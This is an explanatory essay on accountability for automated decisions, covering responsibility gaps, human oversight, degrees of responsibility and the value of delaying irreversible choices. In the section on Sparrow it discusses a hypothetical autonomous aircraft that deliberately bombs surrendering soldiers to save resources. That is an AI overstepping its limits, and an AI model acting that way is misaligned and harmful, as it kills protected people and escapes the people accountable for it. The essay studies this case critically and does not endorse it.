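# Accountability for algorithmic decisions: who answers at each decision point, and which irreversible decisions should stay with people

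## What it means to answer for an automated decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or shape decisions about people. Banks use it to sort loan applications, welfare agencies to check claims, and armed forces to pick out targets. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers both systems that learn from data and systems that only apply fixed rules. The people who commission a system, build it, set its limits, sign off its outputs and deal with complaints often work in different organisations. Someone harmed by a wrong decision may find that none of them has to explain it.

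Automated decisions raise the questions of who should answer for each choice that led to the result, and which decisions people should make themselves because the harm from a mistake cannot be undone.

### Actor, forum and consequence

"Accountability" often means little more than good behaviour. Research on algorithms has mostly used a narrower meaning from the study of government. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted to establish whether the European Union suffered from accountability deficits, so he needed a definition he could check against real institutions.

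A forum is whoever can demand the explanation. Bovens lists parliaments, voters and the press, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional bodies, and organised groups of citizens or clients. An actor usually faces several forums, which apply different standards. A court will ask whether a bank's refusal of a loan was lawful, while a financial supervisor may care more about whether the bank lends prudently.

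Each part of Bovens's definition of accountability rules something out. A bank that publishes a description of its scoring method is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular forum examines that description. Consulting customers before a system goes live is participation, because there is no conduct yet to judge. A manager's order to staff is control rather than accountability. Bovens thought hardest about the last element, the possibility of consequences. He kept it because that possibility, even if no consequences ever follow, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He wrote "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without the power to punish. Bad publicity and vetoes also count as consequences.

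*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same structure to AI and illustrates it with Magna Carta. Clause 61 of the 1215 charter set up a forum of twenty-five barons, any four of whom could take a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by armed force if he refused. Kun adds a further step, that judgement should lead to changes in the system. This step matters more for software than for a single official's lapse because an uncorrected model will treat the next similar applicant the same way.

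In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise in a conscientious official, which a bank may have without answering to anyone.

### Cause, blame and liability

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. A safety driver was inside to take over when needed. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) discuss the case in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using four senses of "responsible" that go back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

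*Causal responsibility* is the broadest kind. On the test Porter and colleagues recommend, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Both the driver's failure to intervene and the engineering failures that left the car depending on her meet this test. *Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties attached to a position, such as watching the road. *Moral responsibility* requires, beyond causation, that the person could have chosen otherwise and foreseen the consequences, and blame is fair only if she also fell short of a standard of care. *Legal liability* exposes someone to punishment or a duty to pay. In this case, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit.

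Porter and colleagues think she was negligent, so holding her liable was not simply a mistake. But her liability reflected only part of what caused the death. Liability can also fall on people who caused none of the harm. *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on the same four senses, gives the example of vicarious responsibility, as when an employer answers for an employee's wrong without having contributed to it.

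Accountability is a separate matter. The driver had to answer to the criminal court, which never had to judge the company, although a safety regulator or a legislature could still have demanded an explanation from it. The actor who must explain also need not be the one who did the damage. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that people may become accountable because of their rank, their ability to explain, or their wealth. An organisation can therefore decide in advance who will answer for a given choice, but not who will deserve the blame.

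Software cannot answer for a decision. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and they argue that AI systems are not moral agents either, because such systems cannot choose to act differently.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a €12,000 loan to replace her work van. The bank buys credit scores from an outside company. In the EU AI Act's terms, the scoring company is the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the bank is the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) adopts these terms for general use. The woman scores 574 out of 1,000, and the bank's software marks every application below 600 for refusal. A loan officer confirms the refusal, and the system sends her a letter and records the decision.

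Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide such a process into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and ask different questions about each. The score of 574 is a prediction, and the question is whether it is accurate and fair. The mark for refusal is a recommendation, which needs proper grounds. The officer's confirmation is the decision, and the questions are whether she exercised judgement and could actually have rejected the recommendation. Sending the letter and recording the refusal is execution, and the questions are whether it was authorised and whether anyone can reverse it. Darapaneni and colleagues offer this as their own synthesis. The law can also draw the boundaries differently. Baum and Laux cite a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

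The four stages cover only the minutes in which the bank handles the application. Much of the outcome was settled months earlier, and some of it is still open after the letter arrives. A decision point is any step at which someone could have chosen differently and changed the outcome. The loan has at least these:

| Decision point | A choice that could have changed the outcome |
|---|---|
| Whether to automate | Have officers judge each file without a score |
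| Which score to use | Buy from another company, or build one in-house |
| What to optimise | Predict full repayment in the end, not a missed instalment in the first year |
| Which data to use | Add records of rent and household bills for people who have rarely borrowed |
| Where to set the threshold | Refuse below 550 instead of 600 |
| What to check before scoring | Let the applicant correct her record |
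| How to present the result | Mark scores near the line "review", not "refuse" |
| Whether to accept the recommendation | Read her accounts and override it |
| What to send and record | Hold the refusal for a day before it takes effect |
| How to hear an appeal | Give the file to someone who has not seen the score |
| When to switch off | Suspend the score once mistaken refusals pass a set number |

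Setting the threshold involves a judgement about whose losses count. Suppose the bank earns €900 on a loan of this kind if the customer repays and loses €6,000 on average if she defaults. With a probability *p* of default, lending is profitable on average when 900 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 6,000 × *p*, or when *p* is below about 13 percent. If a score of 600 corresponds to that risk, the bank has set the threshold at its own break-even point. Whoever set it there left out the harm a wrong refusal does to the woman with the van, by choice or oversight.

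With so many choices in so many places, an outsider will struggle to work out who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways forums deal with it. They can treat the whole organisation as the actor, hold the person at the top answerable, hold any member answerable for everything, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. He finds the last the most morally adequate, but it is the hardest for a forum that cannot see inside the organisation. (A responsibility gap is a different problem, in which no person meets the conditions for responsibility.) A forum could start from an accountability map, a document that names, for each decision point, who decides, who answers, to whom and on what evidence.

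### In, on and out of the loop

The usual reply to worries about automation is that a human remains "in the loop". *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, uses this vocabulary to classify robotic weapons by their degree of human control. A human-in-the-loop weapon delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can select and attack targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts without any human input.

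Baum and Laux turn the distinction into a test that also works for a bank. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process yields no decision without her contribution. A person on the loop is a switch, because the process runs by default and she can stop or change it. If the loan officer is off sick, refusals wait unsent in the first arrangement and go out on time in the second. An older scale of automation levels treats the step from "acts if the human approves" to "gives the human limited time to veto" as one more increment, but Baum and Laux argue that this step changes the kind of role the person has. Timing also matters. An auditor who reads last month's refusals can change the system for future applicants, but that doesn't help applicants whose refusals have already taken effect.

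A person can be the gate without thinking about the decision. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as in the loop however routine it is. Human Rights Watch made a similar point about the switch, and classed weapons as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. According to the EDPS, a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. This tendency is called automation bias, a term that also covers missing what the machine fails to flag. A heavy workload makes it worse. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a reviewer who handles about 300 proposals a day about loan accounts, which in an eight-hour day leaves 96 seconds for each. The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, but a low rate may mean either that the recommendations are good or that nobody is checking them.

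Some researchers think the phrase "human in the loop" misleads when people apply it to the decision systems now in use. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares its indiscriminate use to greenwashing. It objects that the metaphor comes from robot control, where sensor readings flow in and instructions flow back, while a decision system normally has no such return path. The paper accepts the phrase where a real loop exists, as in robot control or in systems that keep learning from human feedback. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises, and to machine learning, where human responses become training data. So a bank could truthfully advertise a human in the loop whose only job was to label old applications. The complaint seems right about the slogan, but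 it has less force against the gate-and-switch test, which anyone with access to the bank's process can apply by asking what happens when the person is absent.

### What can be undone

Decisions also differ in how far a mistake can be repaired, and their effects fall into three grades. Some effects are *restorable*. If the bank finds within a week that it scored the wrong person's record, it can approve the loan, correct its files and leave the applicant roughly where she would have been. Other effects are *compensable*. If the correction takes three months and she loses a delivery contract for want of a van, the bank can't give back those months, but it can compensate her for the lost income. Only effects that are neither restorable nor compensable make a decision irreversible in the strict sense. A clear example is a strike that kills a person whom the software wrongly identified as a fighter.

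A decision's grade of reversibility depends on what happens to the person, not on whether the record can be changed. A clerk can reverse a refusal in the database long after the applicant has lost the contract. The grade can also get worse with time. A slow appeal may turn an error that could have been undone into one that can only be compensated, and if a business fails in the meantime, its owner may also lose a home or a marriage. People will disagree about when compensation is adequate, so where the last grade begins is partly a moral judgement.

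Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the fact. It still protects people beforehand, since actors who expect questions behave more carefully, and for restorable and compensable errors the forum can usually order some repair. After a wrongful death, the forum can punish those responsible and change the system, but the person who had most reason to demand an explanation is dead. This is one reason for reserved decisions, which a rule requires a person to make. The rule has to specify which step it reserves, because an officer who must approve every strike may have had no say in the threshold that put a name on the target list.

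## Philosophical and formal accounts of who is responsible

Everyone who contributed to a mistaken strike may have an excuse. The officer did not set the threshold, the analyst who set it may never have seen the target's name, and the engineers who trained the model may not have known what the army would use it for. Philosophers disagree about whether all these excuses could be valid at once, leaving nobody responsible for a wrongful death.

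### Many hands and three other barriers

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, credit the classic account of the problem of many hands to Bovens and to the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who wrote about it in 1980. They point out that ministries and companies can have this problem even when no computer is involved.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to software in 1996 and listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. She relied on Joel Feinberg's analysis of blame, under which a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it and her action was faulty. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later reexamined the barriers to see what machine learning had changed.

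The problem of many hands is that it is hard to tell who caused a harm when many people contributed to it. In a software company, separate teams make the development decisions and write modules that depend on other people's software and on hardware that may fail. Machine learning involves still more people, because a small firm often adapts a model that a large company has trained to a narrow use. If the adapted model treats some loan applicants unfairly, the fault may lie with the large company for not stating what its model was unfit for, with the small firm for not checking, or with both.

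Calling software errors "bugs" makes it hard to see when someone is at fault. Programmers have long described errors as a natural hazard of large systems, although better tools keep making it negligent to allow errors that were once unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues think that machine learning also leads people to treat more errors as unavoidable, since everyone expects a statistical model to be wrong sometimes. They imagine a skin-cancer detector with a tested accuracy of 94 percent. Its developers can attribute any missed cancer to the expected 6 percent. If accuracy falls after launch, they can call that a bug too, even if the cause was carelessness.

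Treating the computer as a scapegoat hides the person responsible. Nissenbaum compares it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a part in the death but intended nothing. In the remaining barrier, ownership without liability, software companies openly use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for the harm their products do.

These barriers make the responsible person hard to identify, or let that person escape blame, but they don't show that no one is responsible. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through the many people involved as a solvable technical challenge.

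### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) makes the stronger claim that for some harms, nobody is responsible.

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and the operator who relies on the specification takes control over from the manufacturer.
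3. Nobody can specify in advance how a machine that learns in use will behave. Its rules change with its surroundings, and it has to make some mistakes in order to learn.
4. Often no operator can supervise it either, because it works too fast, has information she lacks, or stands where no expert is available.
5. For some of the harm such machines do, therefore, nobody had the control that justice requires.
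6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do their work.

Matthias concludes that morality and law have to find a new way of dealing with the gap. He illustrates the second premise with a candle. If it burns normally and sets fire to the house, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. For the third premise, he imagines a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait. For the fourth premise, he uses a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Having a pathologist confirm each result would solve the problem, but the program is meant for places that have no pathologist.

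The third premise is true of fewer systems than it may seem. If a provider retrains the bank's credit score once a year and tests each version before release, the score's behaviour is fixed for the year. Nobody can foresee which applicant it will misjudge, but the provider and the bank can estimate how many. Matthias anticipates this reply and rejects it, arguing that a statistical fact about a machine is no guarantee against errors. That seems too quick, because we blame a driver who speeds through a village for taking the risk, even though she doesn't know whom she will hit or whether she will hit anyone.

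Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different matter. It is the matter that counts in deciding who should answer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can be culpable for the civilians it kills. So can a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that its behaviour is not sufficiently predictable. They are less sure about developers, who have less power over such decisions. On this view, when no one is responsible for the machine's output itself, someone can still be responsible for an earlier decision that led to the harm. The gap remains for harms that happen even though everyone has taken reasonable care.

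### Sparrow and the surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) draws a different conclusion from a similar gap. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and shown that they want to surrender. The AI does this deliberately, not through a targeting error, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge.

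Sparrow considers the programmers, the officer who ordered the weapon's use, and the weapon itself, and finds it unsatisfactory to hold any of them responsible. The more the weapon pursues its own ends, the less fair it is to blame the people who built or deployed it. But it is also difficult to see how anyone could hold a machine responsible.

He then adds the premise that fighting a war is unjust unless someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it. He writes that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are owed an explanation. Without identifiable culprits there could also be no war-crimes trials, which would have disastrous effects on how armies fight. Sparrow accepts that individual accidents may be nobody's fault. He objects to weapons, including anti-personnel mines, whose nature typically makes it impossible to find a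 responsible person. He concludes that using fully autonomous weapons would be unethical, whereas Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among its members, so there is no need to pick one culprit from Sparrow's list. The example also depends on a machine with something like motives. Sparrow himself says that "fire and forget" missiles raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. His main argument therefore doesn't apply to software that ranks names for an officer to approve, where the difficulty is the problem of many hands. His warning about human operators does apply there. He thinks human approval avoids his dilemma for now, but that the pace of battle will make the operator a handicap and put armies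 under pressure to remove her.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has conflated four problems, each involving a different kind of missing responsibility.

| Gap | What is missing | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to each other | A doctor who cannot explain to a patient the diagnosis she reached with software |
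| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to a public forum | A government that bases decisions on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits |

Matthias was writing about the culpability gap. The other three gaps can arise even when the software does not learn. In public administration, for example, case workers who met citizens in person used to have considerable discretion. Much of it has passed to the programmers who translate legislation into code and to data analysts, often at outside companies, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors who could not or would not explain errors in some American states' welfare systems.

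The active responsibility gap concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. An IT manager may believe that her product's effects on people's privacy are not her concern. A soldier may know the law of war but lack the training to apply it to a new weapon, or the strength to resist a superior's pressure. The manager needs to learn that she has a duty, while the soldier needs training and support.

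Separating the gaps matters because a forum can close some without closing others. If a bank names a manager who must explain any refusal on request, including refusals that were nobody's fault, it closes an accountability gap but leaves the culpability gap open. An explainable model would help the doctor talk to her patient, but it wouldn't make the IT manager take moral obligations more seriously.

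### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control" as a remedy for all four gaps. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a philosophical theory in 2018. In engineering, a person controls a machine when her actions reliably cause its behaviour, as when a driver turns the wheel. The theory instead requires the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines to fit human reasons and capacities, and it sets two conditions.

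*Tracking* requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. Suppose the bank refuses some applicants because they are unlikely to repay. If an applicant's score drops because she moved to a poorer street, although she is as likely to repay as before, the process no longer responds to that reason. Nobody has to write the bank's values into the code, since a loan officer who notices and corrects the error also keeps the process responsive to the bank's reason. A self-driving car in a dedicated lane with signs it can read may meet the condition without supervision, while a system that reprograms itself in use may not.

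*Tracing* requires at least one person, somewhere in design, development or use, who understands what the system can and cannot do, is aware that others may legitimately hold her to account for its behaviour, and is capable of living up to that role. Suppose the provider's engineers know that the score is unreliable for self-employed people and assume that the bank allows for this. The bank's credit manager knows that she answers for refusals, but thinks the score works equally well for everyone. No one has both the understanding and the awareness, so no one meets the condition, even if an officer has signed every refusal.

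The example shows what the theory adds to the requirement for a human in the loop, since a signature meets that requirement but does nothing to satisfy the tracing condition. The theory is weakest in its use of the word "relevant". The bank, the applicant and the regulator have different reasons, and a process can follow the bank's policy faithfully while ignoring the applicant's interests. The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count, so someone has to decide. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) also finds an ambiguity in current accounts of meaningful human control and offers a way to resolve it. Tracing is limited too, because it ensures that a suitable person exists but not that any forum will ever question her.

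### Do we need to close the gap?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology opens a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of system. This is a good answer to the worry that an unforeseeable harm leaves us with nothing to ask of anybody, because we can still ask for explanations and changes. It is a weaker answer to Matthias, who worried about injustice. If people go on blaming when nobody meets the conditions for fair blame, the practice becomes unfair, and the likely victim is an operator with little real control, known as the moral crumple zone.

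John Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps and welcomes some of them. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something of moral importance, such as choosing which of two patients gets the last ventilator. People cope by telling themselves that the choice was easy, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the result. A machine could make the choice and spare people some of this burden, but only if we accept that nobody is then responsible for it. Few automated decisions are tragic in this sense. A bank that refuses a loan based on the wrong person's record has made a mistake. Even in the ventilator case, whoever decides to use the machine and whoever approves its rule can answer for those decisions.

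Simpson and Müller (2016), whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci examine, also accept some gaps, but for a different reason. Society tolerates the occasional bridge collapse when everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller argue that it can tolerate similar failures of AI, provided that the technology lowers the total risk, keeps the risk to each individual as small as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but doubt that this argument shows which ones, because engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge involves, while people disagree about what it involves for AI. They also fear that experts would decide what is "technically feasible", and that those experts may honestly believe they did all that anyone could expect. They note that courts judging medical negligence have been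 moving away from relying on professional opinion alone.

In the 1990s, Nissenbaum proposed strict liability for software developers, who would pay for the harm their products cause even if they did nothing wrong, as manufacturers of hazardous materials can be required to. Victims would no longer need to work out which of the many people involved was at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that knowing who pays does not establish who was responsible or how to prevent the next case. Strict liability also leaves risky conduct unpunished until it causes provable harm, and a rich company can treat compensation as a running cost.

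Another reply is that the group can be responsible. Suppose the bank's complaints team knows that the score handles self-employed income incorrectly, its purchasing team knows that the provider sells a corrected version, and the two teams never talk. No single employee knows enough to act, but together they do, and the bank could fix the problem. Matthias's control condition may therefore hold for an organisation when it holds for none of its members. Critics doubt that an organisation can know anything beyond what its members know. A practical objection is that if the organisation is fined, shareholders and possibly customers bear the cost, and the fine may never affect the managers who keep the teams apart.

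Trystan Goetze's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA) shifts the focus from *being* responsible to *taking* responsibility. Parents don't control everything their children do, but we expect them to apologise, explain and help put things right. Goetze thinks the makers and users of a decision system are in a similar position because their professional identity is tied to what it does, so they should explain its decisions, and replace it if they can't. This duty covers cases that no one could foresee, where no one can be blamed. But it depends on people's willingness to accept it, and Goetze offers it as an addition to formal rules.

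More recent work, though not mainly about blame, helps to shrink the problem. Kun argued in 2025 that judgement should lead to changes in the system. If so, a forum can demand those changes even when it finds no one to blame. Baum and Laux's 2026 test, based on what happens when the person is absent, can be used to check Matthias's fourth premise for a particular process. If no loan refusal goes out without an officer, she at least had the power to stop it, though she may not have known enough to use that power.

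### Measuring degrees of responsibility

All of these arguments treat causing a harm as something a person either did or did not do. When many people contribute to a harm, it would help to have degrees of responsibility. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) offers a definition of these degrees from computer science.

The simplest test of whether something caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have failed to happen without it. This test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made a difference, so the test implies that nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore also ask whether a vote would have made a difference if some other things had been changed. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it decisive.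 Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

At 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides, making the count 6 to 5, before one voter's switch could reverse the result. So *k* = 5 and each voter scores 1/6. At 6 to 5, any one of the six winning voters could reverse the result by switching, so *k* = 0 and each of them scores 1.

The same arithmetic works for a pipeline. Suppose the scoring company has mixed up the van owner's record with that of someone in debt, and the bank's software has read her income as zero. Either fault alone is enough for a refusal, so each becomes decisive only once the other is corrected. Therefore *k* = 1, and each fault scores 1/2.

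Now suppose the only fault was the mixed-up record, and three checks could have caught it: the scoring company's own test, the bank's trial run and the officer's review. All three failed. If any one of them had worked, the woman would have had her loan, so each failure scores 1.

Adding a fourth failed check to the pipeline would not lower anyone's score, so "someone else should have caught it" is no excuse on this measure. If all three checks would have caught the error, however, each is only 1/3 responsible for catching it, since the two others would have to fail before that check became decisive. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to assess fault tolerance, because the failure of any component with a score of 1 brings the system down.

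The scores need not add up to 1. They total 3 for the three failed checks and 11/6 for the eleven voters, so a court would need a further rule to divide up damages with them.

They also depend on how someone has described the situation. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, models a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started, and then one in wet woods that needed both. The events are the same in both models, but the analyst has a different view of how the fire works. Halpern considers this an advantage because it makes people argue about which model fits the world. The analyst's choice of variables matters even more. A model of a lung cancer case that has no variable for smoking cannot identify smoking as the cause. Similarly, if a model of the refused loan starts when the application arrives, it cannot assign any responsibility to the manager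 who decided to buy the score. The formula is useful only after someone has listed the decision points.

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as her average responsibility across the situations she thought possible, weighted by their probability. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose the loan officer believed that 2 refusals in 100 rested on the wrong person's record, and that her signature was decisive each time. Her degree of blame for a wrongful refusal is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. If she could have learned from the complaints file on her desk that the true figure was 20 in 100, her degree of blame based on what she should have known is 0.2.

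With this definition, Matthias's gap can be stated precisely as a harm for which somebody's responsibility is 1 and everybody's blame is close to 0. The disagreement is then about which knowledge to use when calculating blame. Those who think that a commander should have known better would use the knowledge she ought to have had. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ on this. Some use what the person actually believed beforehand, some what she should have believed, and some what she believed afterwards.

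There is some evidence that the Chockler–Halpern measure describes how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. A version of the measure predicted how much responsibility participants assigned to each player more accurately than either a simple test of whether the player had made the difference or a measure of how far off the player's count was. These results may not carry over to settings such as a welfare agency.

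Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the alternatives a person had out of their formula, though both matter morally. They say that Truman was without question partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that judging his decision means looking at what else he could have done. The formula also leaves out people's duties, so an officer whose job was to check the file and a passer-by who saw it would get the same score if either could have stopped the refusal. And it counts changes without weighing them, so correcting one digit and rebuilding the whole model each count as one change if the analyst has given each one variable.

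### Tracing a model's behaviour to its training

Calculating a degree of responsibility means searching through combinations of changes. Eleven yes-or-no decision points give only 2,048 combinations, but the number doubles with each added point, and training a neural network involves far too many steps for this. Most models are also trained in stages, perhaps under different owners. They are pretrained on general data, then fine-tuned for a task, then adjusted to behave as their developers want. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, offer a way to work out how much each stage contributed to what the finished model does.

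Zhang and colleagues define the effect of a training stage as the difference between how well the finished model performs on an input and how well it would have performed without that stage's updates. Measuring this directly requires training the model again without the stage, which is expensive, so they estimate it from records of the original training. For each update in the stage, they approximate how the change it made to the model carried through all the later updates. They add up these effects and multiply the total by how sensitive the model's performance on the input is to such changes. Only the multiplication depends on the input, so an auditor can reuse the rest for any number of inputs.

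To test the estimates, they retrained models with a stage left out and compared the results with the estimates. The average correlation was about 0.95 on images of handwritten digits, and ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 across three stages for a language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments. It was lower on photographs of faces, at 0.55 for the first stage and 0.84 for the last. The method also found stages that had led a model to learn the wrong thing. In the faces data, hair colour is correlated with gender, so a model meant to recognise blonde hair may pick up on gender instead. Skipping the two stages that the method ranked as most accountable reduced how much the model picked up on gender, and skipping the lowest-ranked stage increased it.

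The estimates are worse for earlier stages. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that grows exponentially with the number of training steps remaining, so pretraining, which is often done by a distant company, is the hardest stage to assess. In another test, they spread deliberately poisoned examples evenly through the training data instead of concentrating them in a few batches, and the method was worse at identifying them. They leave open whether the method will work at the scale of the largest models.

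The method also has a problem in principle, because skipping one stage at a time is the simple test of a cause again. If two stages each taught the model the same bias, leaving out either one might change little, and both could score close to zero, just as no single voter changes the result of an 11 to 0 vote. Zhang and colleagues also use "accountability" to mean a causal effect, not Bovens's relation between an actor and a forum, so someone still has to find out who ran the stage and whether they were careless.

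The method needs a record of the whole training run, including its settings and the intermediate states of the training algorithm. A bank that buys a finished score will not normally have this record. In most cases only the provider could do the analysis, and an outsider would see the result only if the provider chose to share it or a forum could compel it to.

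## Arguments for and against keeping irreversible decisions with people

Tracing a wrongful strike back to a careless training stage comes too late for the person it killed, so many writers want a human to make such decisions. Irreversibility is clearly a reason to take more care, but it is less clear that it is a reason to have a human decide. The economics of irreversible decisions helps to separate these two claims.

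### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered an authority choosing whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or open it to logging. The authority doesn't yet know what either use is worth, and it cannot restore the forest once it is logged. As Sunstein explains in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), they showed that it is worth paying something to wait for the missing information. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result about a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Planners who treat the average outcome as certain will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

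Suppose an irreversible action gains 100 if the facts are as they seem and loses 80 if they are not, and the two cases are equally likely. Doing nothing gains and loses nothing.

- Acting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10.
- Waiting costs 5 and reveals the facts, so the decider acts only in the good case. That is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 5 = 45.

Waiting is better by 35, although acting at once was already worthwhile on average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula:

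option value = E[max(act, don't act)] − max(E[act], E[don't act])

E is the average over what might turn out to be true. The first term, 50 here, is the average result of choosing after learning the facts. The second, 10, is the best average result of choosing beforehand. The option value is the difference, 40, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the loss from delay is smaller than 40. The option value is never negative, because someone who knows the facts can always make the choice she would have made without them. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have worked with the average anyway.

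Waiting has this value only if the decider learns something in the meantime. If she doesn't, waiting is worth 10 − 5 = 5, and she should act at once. She should also act at once if undoing a mistake would leave her with a total loss of less than 10, because acting and then correcting would be better than waiting. The example is an all-or-nothing choice, like a strike. For choices of degree, such as the length of a prison sentence, economists have disputed how widely the result holds. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it holds widely and that the real exceptions are special cases.

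The calculation is the same whoever decides. Suppose that waiting allows a check that is right 70 percent of the time, whether or not the action is justified, and that the action goes ahead only if the check finds no problem. The result is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 80 − 5 = 18. With a check that is right 90 percent of the time, it is 36. An officer reading the file or a second program could do the check, and by this calculation the better choice is whichever is right more often. An officer who approves everything is worse than no check, because she changes nothing and the delay still subtracts 5.

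In *Metis AI*, a paper on computer-based work that is hard to automate, Li (2026) argues that software built to maximise expected value leaves out the value of waiting and so commits too early. But a programmer can add that value to the calculation, and Fisher's admission suggests that human analysts also left it out for years.

### Severe losses and disputed values

Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, since nobody can get back an afternoon spent playing tennis. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody takes special precautions against it. He draws a comparison with preliminary injunctions, which American courts use to halt something before a trial. The person asking for one must show a risk of harm that is both irreparable and serious.

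He then separates two meanings of irreversible harm. One is the loss of options, which the calculation measures. The other is the loss of something different in kind from money. People who mourn an extinct species mean more than that it would be expensive to replace. This second meaning is a problem for the calculation because somebody had to enter the loss as 80. If the loss is a human life, that number expresses a moral judgement, and waiting will not reveal the correct number.

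Li describes a similar difficulty using the organisational theorist Karl Weick's distinction between uncertainty, where information is missing, and equivocality, where people read the same information differently. A 72-year-old has advanced lung cancer and two other illnesses, and the family disagrees about whether to treat the cancer aggressively or make the patient comfortable. A better scan reduces the uncertainty about how the tumour will respond, but it can't settle how much suffering a few more months are worth. Li concludes that equivocal questions need human deliberation. This is a good argument even if machines are accurate, but it only supports having people settle the values. Once the patient has said what matters most, a program might still be better at identifying the treatment that best serves that priority.

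### Weizenbaum and Moor on judgement

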